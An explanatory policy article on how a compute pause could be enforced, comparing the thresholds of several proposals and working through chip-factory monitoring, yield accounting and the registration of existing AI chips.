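# Enforcing a compute pause: chip factories, smuggling and the search for hidden AI clusters

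## What a compute pause forbids and what enforcement has to achieve

A compute pause is a national or international rule that forbids AI training above a set amount of computation or halts the growth of AI computing capacity. Compute here means either the processing capacity of a set of machines or the total calculation used to train and run an AI system. Most people who propose such a rule fear that AI systems far more capable than today's would slip out of human control, and they want to stop or slow development until someone knows how to prevent that. They differ by a factor of a thousand on where to set the limit, but they agree that enforcement has to start with knowing where the world's AI chips are and how they are being used.

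### Why the proposals act on chips

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers through an enormous number of calculations. Developers run these calculations on AI chips, specialized processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, and network thousands of chips into a cluster to work on one task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gathered public data on more than 500 of these clusters, found that the leading ones now hold more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A project of that size leaves traces in suppliers' and utilities' records and in satellite images.

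The chips also depend on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory; three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need; and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own emerging supply chain, so these bottlenecks are slightly less complete than the list suggests.

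Another reason to limit compute is that an inspector can count chips and hours before a training run starts. A limit on dangerous capabilities would address the risk more directly, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This is the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Testing the finished model comes late and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, an objection that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) raise in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, their plan for a "Compute Pause Button".

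Compute is an imperfect proxy for AI capability. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, according to the research that Scher and colleagues rely on. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models over time. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient general-purpose training and let officials lower the limits at short notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

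### Units, and how long a training run takes

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. The MIRI draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual operations in the developer's number format, whichever is higher, so that developers cannot lower the count by switching to a less precise format.

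Because chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10^15. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips. Both matter in practice, but less than raw speed, according to the draft's commentary.

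Training time then follows from a single division:

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that chips deliver in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under three days, 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^27 in almost eight years.

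The rule limits total compute, so an evader can use fewer chips by running them for longer. Over a full year at 40% utilization, about 80 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP, about 800 reach 10^25 and about 80,000 reach 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so the smallest of those clusters would draw roughly 80 kilowatts and the largest roughly 80 megawatts. Enforcers would therefore have to look for very different objects under a ban at 10^24 FLOP than under one at 10^27.

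### The proposals and their thresholds

The MIRI draft has the strictest numbers. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 FLOP up to that limit, and leave smaller runs alone. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They set the limit low as a margin against better algorithms. Developers have openly released many of these models, and the draft would let people keep running them but forbid further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP.

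The draft also sets a threshold for hardware. Any set of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared facility, a data center that its owner has reported and that inspectors may monitor. Chips count as one set if they share a location, if the links between servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident. The draft assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which would let a set of that size reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned 10^24 in two years. With the more cautious figures used above, reaching 10^24 would take five years.

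Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom comes from the campaign group PauseAI, use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a strict prohibition, but the original paper gives it as an example of an "initial ceiling" from existing regulatory proposals, where crossing the line triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the stricter reading may well be what the group intended. Most of the plan concerns tools for stopping a run, including limits built into the chips, a global registry of compute and quotas on chip production.

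Two other plans ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a three-phase programme to prevent human extinction from AI. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for closing the "gates" to superintelligence and building more limited AI tools instead. In Aguirre's worked example, the US executive branch first asks companies, on national security grounds, to stop any new run that might exceed the limit. The example covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there, and it has those operating in the country register runs above 10^25 FLOP in a federal database. Both plans also limit speed. *A Narrow Path* caps a cluster at 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, a cluster running at that cap would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain developers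 long before the training limit did. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and applies to running a model rather than training one.

The newest plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, works differently. This scenario, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, describes it unofficially in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move nearly all of those into data centers that both sides audit. Training would continue there under a ceiling on capabilities. The two countries would raise the ceiling together until AI systems match the best human minds, then hold it there for about a decade.

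| Proposal | Training banned above | H100s that reach the ban in one year | Training supervised above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | about 80 | 10^22 FLOP | Supervised above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (Pause Button) | 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | no figure | no fixed limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | about 80,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Supervised above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s), banned above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
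| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | about 80,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Supervised above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s), banned above 10^20 (about 100,000) |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Moving ceiling on capabilities | not applicable | All training in audited data centers | Registration and inspection of data centers that host AI chips |

The thresholds for the first four plans come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The H100 figures assume 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, and the one-year column assumes 40% utilization.

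Any limit trades safety against ease of enforcement. A low limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but enforcers must then find clusters of a few dozen chips, far smaller than those outside observers can reliably spot. A limit at 10^27 is much easier to police, but it is safe only if nothing terrible happens below it, and that becomes less certain from the first day because efficiency triples each year.

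None of these plans simply stops the growth of compute. The MIRI draft halts AI chip production only where inspectors can't track the chips. Its governing council may also cap yearly output at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits modest expansion, so that no country builds up a stockpile to race ahead after leaving the agreement. The Pause Button's quotas could have a similar effect. Koopmanschap and Barten find production caps in only these two of the eight proposals they compare, so *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* restrict how chips are used but not how many are made. Plan A allows the most growth. Compute is expected to increase a great deal under it, while deliberate efforts hold back algorithms.

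Some commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement criticized that last choice. One preferred a "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of compute but make no special effort to slow algorithmic progress, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another objected that restricting giant data centers won't save anyone if researchers keep publishing better algorithms. To enforce a freeze on the chip supply, enforcers have to stop factories, which are few and easy to spot. If the supply is allowed to grow, they have to keep control of every additional chip for as long as the deal lasts.

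As of October 2026, no country or treaty imposes a compute pause. Tens of thousands of scientists, celebrities and ordinary citizens have signed a petition from late 2025 demanding that nobody build superintelligence until most experts agree that it can be done safely and the public clearly backs it. Scher and colleagues, who cite the petition, concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Plan A argued for a slowdown in July 2026, but even in its own scenario the idea stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029, as Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He also recalls that the US government had recently imposed a temporary ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable because it might be used for hacking and terrorism. That ban restricted the availability of one model and did not limit compute.

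### Three tasks for an enforcer

The enforcer's problem is basically the same whatever the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough computing capacity exists to break the agreement, someone must have it under control. From this they derive three tasks: keeping new chips under control from the factory onward, finding existing chips that their owners have hidden, and stopping the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor.

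Controlling new chips means tracking each one from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored facility. If this works, finding hidden chips becomes much easier, because a search at the start of the agreement is enough. Otherwise, the search has to continue as long as chips keep leaking out of the supply chain. A hidden cluster that can't get new chips also wears out, since AI chips typically last only a few years.

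Scher and colleagues argue that the search for existing chips is necessary even if new and faster chips will soon dwarf the old stock, and they seem to be right. A forbidden training run needs a certain absolute number of chips, whatever fraction of the world's total they represent. Voluntary declarations can't replace the search either, because Washington and Beijing will each assume the other is holding some chips back.

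Inspectors face a different problem with monitored chips, because they must tell permitted workloads from forbidden ones without exposing the owner's secrets. Proposed methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a full set of these measures as sufficient, which is more an assumption than a finding. Inspectors do have a solid fallback if they know where the chips are but can't tell what they are doing, since they can cut the power to the whole building.

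Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers only AI chips, not consumer hardware. That looks defensible for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest decentralized run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. The analysis also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty constraints, any of which might defeat enforcement well before physical limits do.

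The following sections focus on new chips, whose control begins at the factory, and on hidden chips. Existing proposals give both less attention than they give to policing monitored chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the pause forbids smaller clusters.

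## Monitoring the factories that make AI chips

An AI chip spends several months in factories before it reaches a data center, and so few factories make leading AI chips that inspectors could monitor them all. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants can run.

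Counting a factory's output is the hard part of monitoring it. A processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, is about the size of a large postage stamp. A big plant can make hundreds of thousands of them a month, and a sizeable share don't work. An inspector has to establish that the dies missing from the shipment were the defective ones.

### From wafer to server

Nvidia and most other chip designers don't own factories. They send their designs to a foundry, usually TSMC. The foundry starts with a wafer, a blank silicon disc 300 millimeters across. Over roughly three months, the wafer travels in a sealed pod between hundreds of machines that deposit, pattern and etch one thin layer after another. Lithography machines print the patterns by shining light through a template, or mask. For the finest layers, TSMC uses ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. One wafer has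 room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's.

An inspector at this stage can count the blank wafers coming in, the wafers put into production, the passes through each lithography machine and the wafers coming off the line. Someone who wanted to remove chips here would take whole wafers and record them as broken, or process wafers without entering them in the plant's computer system.

Next, a machine touches each die with fine needles to test its circuits and marks it good or bad. A saw then cuts the wafer apart. Testing is probably the easiest step at which to secretly divert a chip, because a good die marked bad looks like every other reject.

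SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack thin memory dies, wire them together vertically and ship the stacks to the packaging plant, where inspectors can compare deliveries with shipments. A memory maker could hide stacks by overstating how many failed, or sell a surplus to an unmonitored buyer.

The packaging plant, most often TSMC's own, mounts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. An inspector can check the number of finished chips against the numbers of dies, stacks and interposers that entered the plant. Each finished chip can carry a serial number for a chip register. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the chips into servers, often eight to a server. Chips can go missing there as spare parts or on boards sent back for repair, although serial numbers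 make them much easier to trace than loose dies.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor this whole chain, including the memory plants. MIRI adds that they could begin with the bottlenecks: HBM, processor dies, the steps after them, and key inputs such as EUV machines.

### What an inspector has to know

The basic tool is an accounting identity that nuclear inspectors also use:

unaccounted wafers = opening stock + wafers started − wafers finished − wafers scrapped − closing stock

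It is important to count the opening stock of unfinished wafers accurately. A plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 30,000 in production when inspectors arrive. If they overlook 1% of those, 300 wafers are unaccounted for before the pause is fully in effect.

A plant's physical capacity provides a first check on its declared output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating the most chips a plant could make from its floor area and number of lithography machines. This would expose a declaration that was far too low, but it would miss a plant that ran at 90% of capacity and declared 85%.

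Machine logs provide a tighter check, but rework can hide undeclared wafers. Suppose a design needs 15 EUV layers, so 10,000 wafers require 150,000 passes through the EUV machines. Operators sometimes rework a wafer by stripping a badly printed pattern and printing it again. With 2% rework, the logs show 153,000 passes. The same 3,000 extra passes could instead produce 200 undeclared wafers, which would contain 8,400 working dies at a 70% yield. Inspectors therefore need the measurements that justified each rework, as well as the total number of passes.

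Fabs already keep much of this information because they need it to find faults. Akomer (2024), who works for the inspection-equipment company Microtronic, describes how plants deliberately shuffle wafers and track their positions at multiple points along the line. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a forum post on factory data, describes in-house electrical tests near the end of the line and a later "final test" of the chip's performance. According to the same post, plants have to store some test results for a time even when nobody looks at them. Inspectors therefore wouldn't need to create a new record-keeping system. But the plant's own staff write the records, and a government that wanted to cheat could order staff to falsify them. Someone therefore has to compare the records with the actual wafers, dies and scrap.

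Yield, the share of dies that work, is hard to pin down even when a plant's operators are honest. The H100 design has 144 groups of cores, and Nvidia sells the chip with 132 or fewer switched on so that it can still sell dies with a few faults. A die with 131 working groups fails the specification for the full version but would work well in a hidden cluster. The MIRI draft treats broken and defective AI chips as functional until officials certify their destruction, and forbids anyone to salvage parts without permission. Applying that rule to factory rejects would cover dies that are unfit for sale but still usable.

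The same plants also make phone processors and other products, so inspectors need to recognize an AI die. Scher and colleagues expect this to be easy for current designs, which have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and distinctive circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory is attached later, but inspectors can still recognize AI dies on the wafer. A wafer holds 60 of these large dies, compared with several hundred small phone processors, and each AI die has distinctive memory connections along its edges. Every product also needs its own set of masks, which inspectors can count and match to the logs.

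A cheater could design chips to avoid these signs, for instance by splitting an AI processor into small dies that resemble something else. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors take samples partway through production and check them for any control mechanisms the agreement requires. Inspectors could also compare the samples with the approved design. This work would take real expertise. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that advanced semiconductors are very difficult to verify. The MIRI draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex.

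### A worked balance

Suppose a plant starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 candidate dies, for a total of 600,000. It declares a yield of 70%, but the true yield is 71%. The table assumes that each chip has one processor die and five memory stacks, as on the H100, and that each interposer wafer holds 30 chips. It leaves out packaging losses for now.

| Monthly count | Consistent with the declaration | Actual, if all working dies become chips | Difference |
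|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Working dies | 420,000 | 426,000 | 6,000 |
| Faulty dies | 180,000 | 174,000 | −6,000 |
| Memory stacks used | 2,100,000 | 2,130,000 | 30,000 |
| Interposer wafers used | 14,000 | 14,200 | 200 |

A difference of one percentage point is enough to hide 6,000 dies a month. If each die becomes the equal of an H100, one month's diversion would supply 75 clusters, each large enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year. Under the Pause Button's limit of 10^25 FLOP, it would supply seven clusters able to reach that limit in a year. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, equipping one such cluster would take more than 13 months of diversion.

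If a plant marks good dies as faulty so that it can divert them, inspectors won't detect this by counting wafers, because no wafers are missing. They can learn more by retesting the rejects. Suppose 6,000 good dies are still among the 180,000 marked as faulty, or one in 30. An inspector who retests 100 rejects at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one that works. Honest plants mislabel some dies too, so the inspector would need to know the normal error rate before accusing anybody. Retesting can't find good dies that have already left the building, but the scrap bin would then be 6,000 dies short, unless someone had topped it up with old scrap.

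Memory and packaging provide independent evidence, since the hidden dies need 30,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 200 interposer wafers beyond what the declared output requires. A die built for HBM can't just use ordinary memory, because its memory connections are part of the design. To make the records match, the cheater would need false figures from the foundry, a memory maker and a packaging plant, possibly in three countries.

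These cross-checks have to be precise, because the gap is only 1.4% of the declared total at each stage. If packaging normally ruins 2% of its input, it destroys 8,400 dies and 42,000 stacks a month. That is more than enough to hide the diversion, so inspectors have to count the ruined chips as carefully as the good ones.

Matching figures at the packaging plant also wouldn't prove that no dies are missing, because somebody could store bare dies until a secret packaging line was ready. Koopmanschap and Barten are reassured that TSMC's packaging has no alternative at comparable scale or yield, but a cheat could manage with less of both. Two hundred interposer wafers a month is a small operation next to 14,000, and someone who isn't trying to make a profit can tolerate poor yield.

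### Inspectors, cameras and monitored exits

Most of the proposed measures come from nuclear and missile treaties. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, outlines a fairly full set for cutting-edge fabs. The owner would report its chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors would check the plant against its declared design, look for undeclared machines and signs of tampering, install instruments on the production line, and watch the exits continuously. Scher and Thiergart add cameras, interviews with employees, inventory audits and a documented chain of custody between companies. They estimate that inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs would be possible within a year, given political will like America's after 9/11, but they describe their estimates as quick and mostly low-confidence.

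The closest precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. According to Scher and colleagues, it allowed 13 years of inspections at designated plants that had made the banned missiles. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, but they could not enter the plant.

Inspecting a chip factory is harder than the comparison suggests. Moving a missile takes a truck, but the 6,000 dies in the example weigh about nine kilograms and would fit in a suitcase. Monitors at a fab would have to search bags and people, and even that wouldn't show whether working dies were mixed in with the scrap, so exit controls make sense only if monitors also have access to the production line.

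Nuclear and slaughterhouse inspections are better models for monitoring inside fabs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. Seals might also work on the pods that carry wafers and the crates in which memory makers ship their stacks. The IAEA also advises builders on how to design plants that are easy to inspect, and similar advice could reduce the cost of monitoring new fabs.

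Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem rather than a technical one, because it has the most important plants and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They propose a similar arrangement for chips.

### Trade secrets

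A foundry's advantage comes from thousands of process settings that took years to find, and competitors can judge how well those settings work from its yields. Inspectors would therefore be asking for some of the most valuable data in the industry. A joint pause would make this problem worse, because Chinese inspectors would be working at TSMC while SMIC, China's largest foundry, tries to catch up with it.

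Arms controllers have dealt with similar fears by limiting what inspectors see. Harack and colleagues mention restricted access, shrouds over sensitive equipment, and external measurements instead of direct viewing. They are optimistic about inspecting data centers, where a visitor would see little beyond the layout, the hardware and its connections. There is less reason for optimism about fabs, where the choice and order of the machines may itself be a secret. Under Baker's scheme, inspectors would examine chips shortly after production. Baker adds that examining the chip-making machines directly might also be feasible, but could be much harder, disrupt production more and raise stronger security concerns. For chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security.

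A more promising reply is to let inspectors count production without learning the recipe. They need to know that a wafer went through a machine, but not at what temperature. A sealed instrument could count wafer pods as they go by and report only the totals. Inspectors could also run their own testers on sample dies and keep only the number that passed.

Cryptographic commitments, which Harack and colleagues describe for private data in general, might protect the logs. The plant would hand over a short digital fingerprint of each day's complete log, which fixes the contents without disclosing them. Inspectors would later examine a small random part of the log and would detect any alteration made after the handover. A log that was false from the start would still have a valid fingerprint, so commitments would only supplement the physical checks.

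None of this fully removes the objection, because anyone who verifies a factory's yield also learns it. The parties would have to decide how much leakage of commercial information they can accept, and negotiations over such details are slow. The verification protocol for the 1991 START nuclear treaty was about 500 pages long, and work on the INF treaty's verification equipment began years before the treaty was signed.

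### China's own production

A joint pause has to cover China's own chip supply chain, which proposals for a chip pause tend to mention only as a caveat after describing the one that runs through TSMC, ASML and the three HBM makers. Huawei designs China's best-known AI processors, the Ascend series, and SMIC is its main domestic manufacturer. SMIC can't get EUV machines because of export controls, so it prints fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines, exposing a layer several times where EUV would need one pass. That takes longer and tends to lower yields. Chinese memory companies, including CXMT, are trying to replace the imported HBM that Huawei's chips have relied on.

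SMIC and Huawei do not publish their wafer starts and yields, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate how many AI chips the companies are making in 2026. Any figure for production at the start of a pause would have to come from a Chinese declaration, and foreign inspectors would have little independent data on past production to check it against.

A struggling producer can also be harder to audit than a large, efficient one. A plant that starts 5,000 wafers a month, again with 60 candidate dies each, makes 300,000 candidates. If its process is young and yields around 30%, the yield might easily swing by five percentage points from one month to the next. That swing is 15,000 dies, more than twice the number that could be concealed at the much larger plant above. Each die would probably be weaker than an H100, but that matters little if the compute threshold is low.

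In China, inspectors would have to rely less on expected yields and more on counting dies and retesting rejects. They would need the same access to Chinese memory and packaging plants, because an unmonitored domestic supplier would defeat the cross-check. Dutch and Japanese export records could help establish how many lithography machines SMIC and its suppliers own, although they wouldn't list equipment made in China.

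### Chip-making machines and secret fabs

Harack and colleagues would track EUV machines to identify every relevant fab. An undeclared machine would be difficult to acquire and keep running, because each is about as big as a bus and needs regular maintenance, and only one company makes them. Baker would extend the reporting to equipment suppliers and monitor their purchases.

The MIRI draft controls chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. Sales of AI chips between member countries carry a presumption of approval, but sales of the machines require consensus on the governing council, which initially gives the United States and China each a veto. The draft also restricts research into better chip manufacturing, partly to prevent new processes from falling outside the controls.

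Koopmanschap and Barten say that a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would probably prevent covert production for years. They note that building a state-of-the-art industry would also be very difficult without the hundreds to thousands of specialists who know how, and that intelligence agencies could monitor those people. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, recommends watching for the construction of new fabs and restricting supplies such as silicon wafers, but it doesn't estimate how small a plant such surveillance could find.

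The claim looks right for leading chips, but a violation doesn't require them. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, was made without EUV on a process that is now several generations old. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of an H100. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year takes about 80 H100s, or about 630 V100s at the same utilization. At 60 candidate dies per wafer and a yield of only 50%, making 630 chips takes 21 wafers. The V100 cluster would use more than three times as much electricity as the H100s and would be awkward to program, but a state could accept both drawbacks. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be a much larger industrial project, requiring about 630,000 chips from 21,000 wafers.

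Someone who needed only 21 wafers would make them covertly in an existing factory rather than build a secret one. Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing capability as the way to evade fab inspections, and under a strict threshold very little capability would need to be concealed. Monitoring only the 20 or so most advanced plants would miss wafers made in older ones. The MIRI draft defines advanced chips broadly enough to include 28-nanometer technology, which is even older than the V100's, and it would monitor any plant that might produce AI chips. That scope is right for a limit of 10^24, but it adds many more factories, most of which have never made an AI chip.

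Koopmanschap and Barten accept that controls on fabs weaken as the threshold falls. They argue that a secret fab would still be bigger and easier to find than the hidden data center it supplied, so the search for data centers would fail first. This holds for a fab in a separate building, but it doesn't help much against a small batch of chips made secretly in a known plant, where there is no new building to find. ASML's customer list will also stop identifying every leading fab if a Chinese company produces its own EUV machines, and Scher and Thiergart worry that highly capable AI could help open up alternative production routes.

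### Stopping production

The MIRI draft would halt untracked plants only until acceptable monitoring is in place. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a wider halt as the worst case, but think it is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and suppliers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that satellite images and electricity readings can help confirm that a whole plant has shut down. A full shutdown also avoids disputes over small differences in yield.

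Shutting down a whole plant also stops its production of phone, car and industrial chips. Banning only AI chips avoids much of that damage, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would still have to check what the remaining production lines were making. They would have to examine wafers and masks, as they would under a quota. Violations would be easier to prove under a complete ban on AI chips, because a single new AI die would be evidence of one, whereas under a quota the inspector has to show that the plant exceeded its limit.

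## Counting the chips already sold and registering new ones

Factory monitoring accounts only for chips made after the inspectors arrive. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. To bring this stock under control, authorities would ask owners what they have and compare the answers with records that others keep.

### Declarations and the records that test them

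The MIRI draft requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network to report them to their own government. The government then sends a register to the coalition's technical body, the permanent staff who would run the agreement. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the hardware that links them. Governments have 120 days to submit the first version and must update it at least every 90 days.

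Some owners will lie, but if declaration is compulsory, failing to declare chips is itself a violation. Inspectors who find 200 undeclared chips in a warehouse don't have to prove what anyone trained on them.

Sales records are the main check on these declarations. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of them from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Investigators need both sets because a significant share of Nvidia's hardware passes through server makers and distributors, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Nvidia's records may therefore list only a server maker as the buyer. To trace a chip further, investigators have to match its serial number from one seller's records to the next until they reach whoever installed it.

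Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programs bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That's plausible for chips bought before anyone expected a pause, but a government that expects one has good reason to buy through front companies.

Once the records are in, the basic calculation is a subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips known to be destroyed

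The last term is the least reliable, because owners have not had to certify what happened to dead chips. If they had sent 3% of the 20 million to recyclers without paperwork, 600,000 chips would look missing even though nobody was hiding any. Sets of 16 or fewer would also look missing, because their owners don't have to declare them.

Cloud companies also hold useful records, since they log chip-hours, chip types and network layouts to bill their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such monitoring as deployable today. A provider that bills for 8 million chip-hours in a 30-day month must have at least 11,000 chips, so a declaration of 10,000 would be false. The method doesn't cover chips that companies run on their own premises, and a customer can avoid attention by splitting its work among several providers.

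A US executive order of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as showing that such reporting is workable, but notes that nobody tested its accuracy against deliberate evasion. The order is thin evidence that reporting would work under a pause, because it lasted 15 months and its threshold was about 6,000 times higher than the one in the MIRI draft.

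Resold chips are harder to follow because they may pass through brokers and repair shops that keep poor records. Customs data can help because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A gap like that gives investigators a trade route to examine, but it doesn't identify who has the servers now.

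### MIRI's plan to gather the chips

The MIRI draft requires declared facilities to be few enough for inspectors to watch them all. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is once inspectors install monitoring equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities. Their owners would retain ownership of the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

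Governments could encourage small owners to cooperate by buying their chips or subsidizing their electricity. Scher and colleagues add that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation.

People with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer could keep them, provided they don't combine them into a larger set or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales above one H100-equivalent, but the draft doesn't require these small holdings to be registered, on the expectation that few will be left. The plan therefore relies on the holdings staying separate, because five owners with 16 H100s each could together reach the draft's limit in a year. Pooling the chips would be illegal, but they wouldn't appear in the register.

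The draft counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report 1,000 chips as burned out and have them repaired elsewhere. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price and destroy them under supervision. Owners couldn't destroy chips on their own, because inspectors would have no way to tell whether the chips had been destroyed or diverted.

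The draft's timetable is inconsistent. The main text gives governments 120 days to register and gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix has them deal with clusters above 10,000 on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest. Starting with the largest makes sense, because a few big facilities hold most of the chips and could break the limit fastest. But on the draft's assumptions, 100 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. The owner of a slightly smaller cluster could start a forbidden run when the agreement takes effect and finish it more than a year before the appendix's final deadline.

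### What the public ownership figures show

Koopmanschap and Barten have attempted a rough public count using Epoch AI's data. They report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, can be traced to an owning company. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data in April, it described 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The Chinese figure also fits, because Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. An inspector reading serial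 numbers needs the number of physical chips, which will be different because one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents and many older chips count as less than one.

The April correction may also affect the result. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, so it counted about 1 million H100-equivalents twice. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the 3.36 million falls to about 2.4 million and the share with a known owner rises to 82%.

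"Traced" is also too strong a word for what Epoch did, because its researchers don't follow individual chips. They start from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. They use analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then compare the result with each company's capital spending. Whatever they can't assign to a large buyer goes into "Other".

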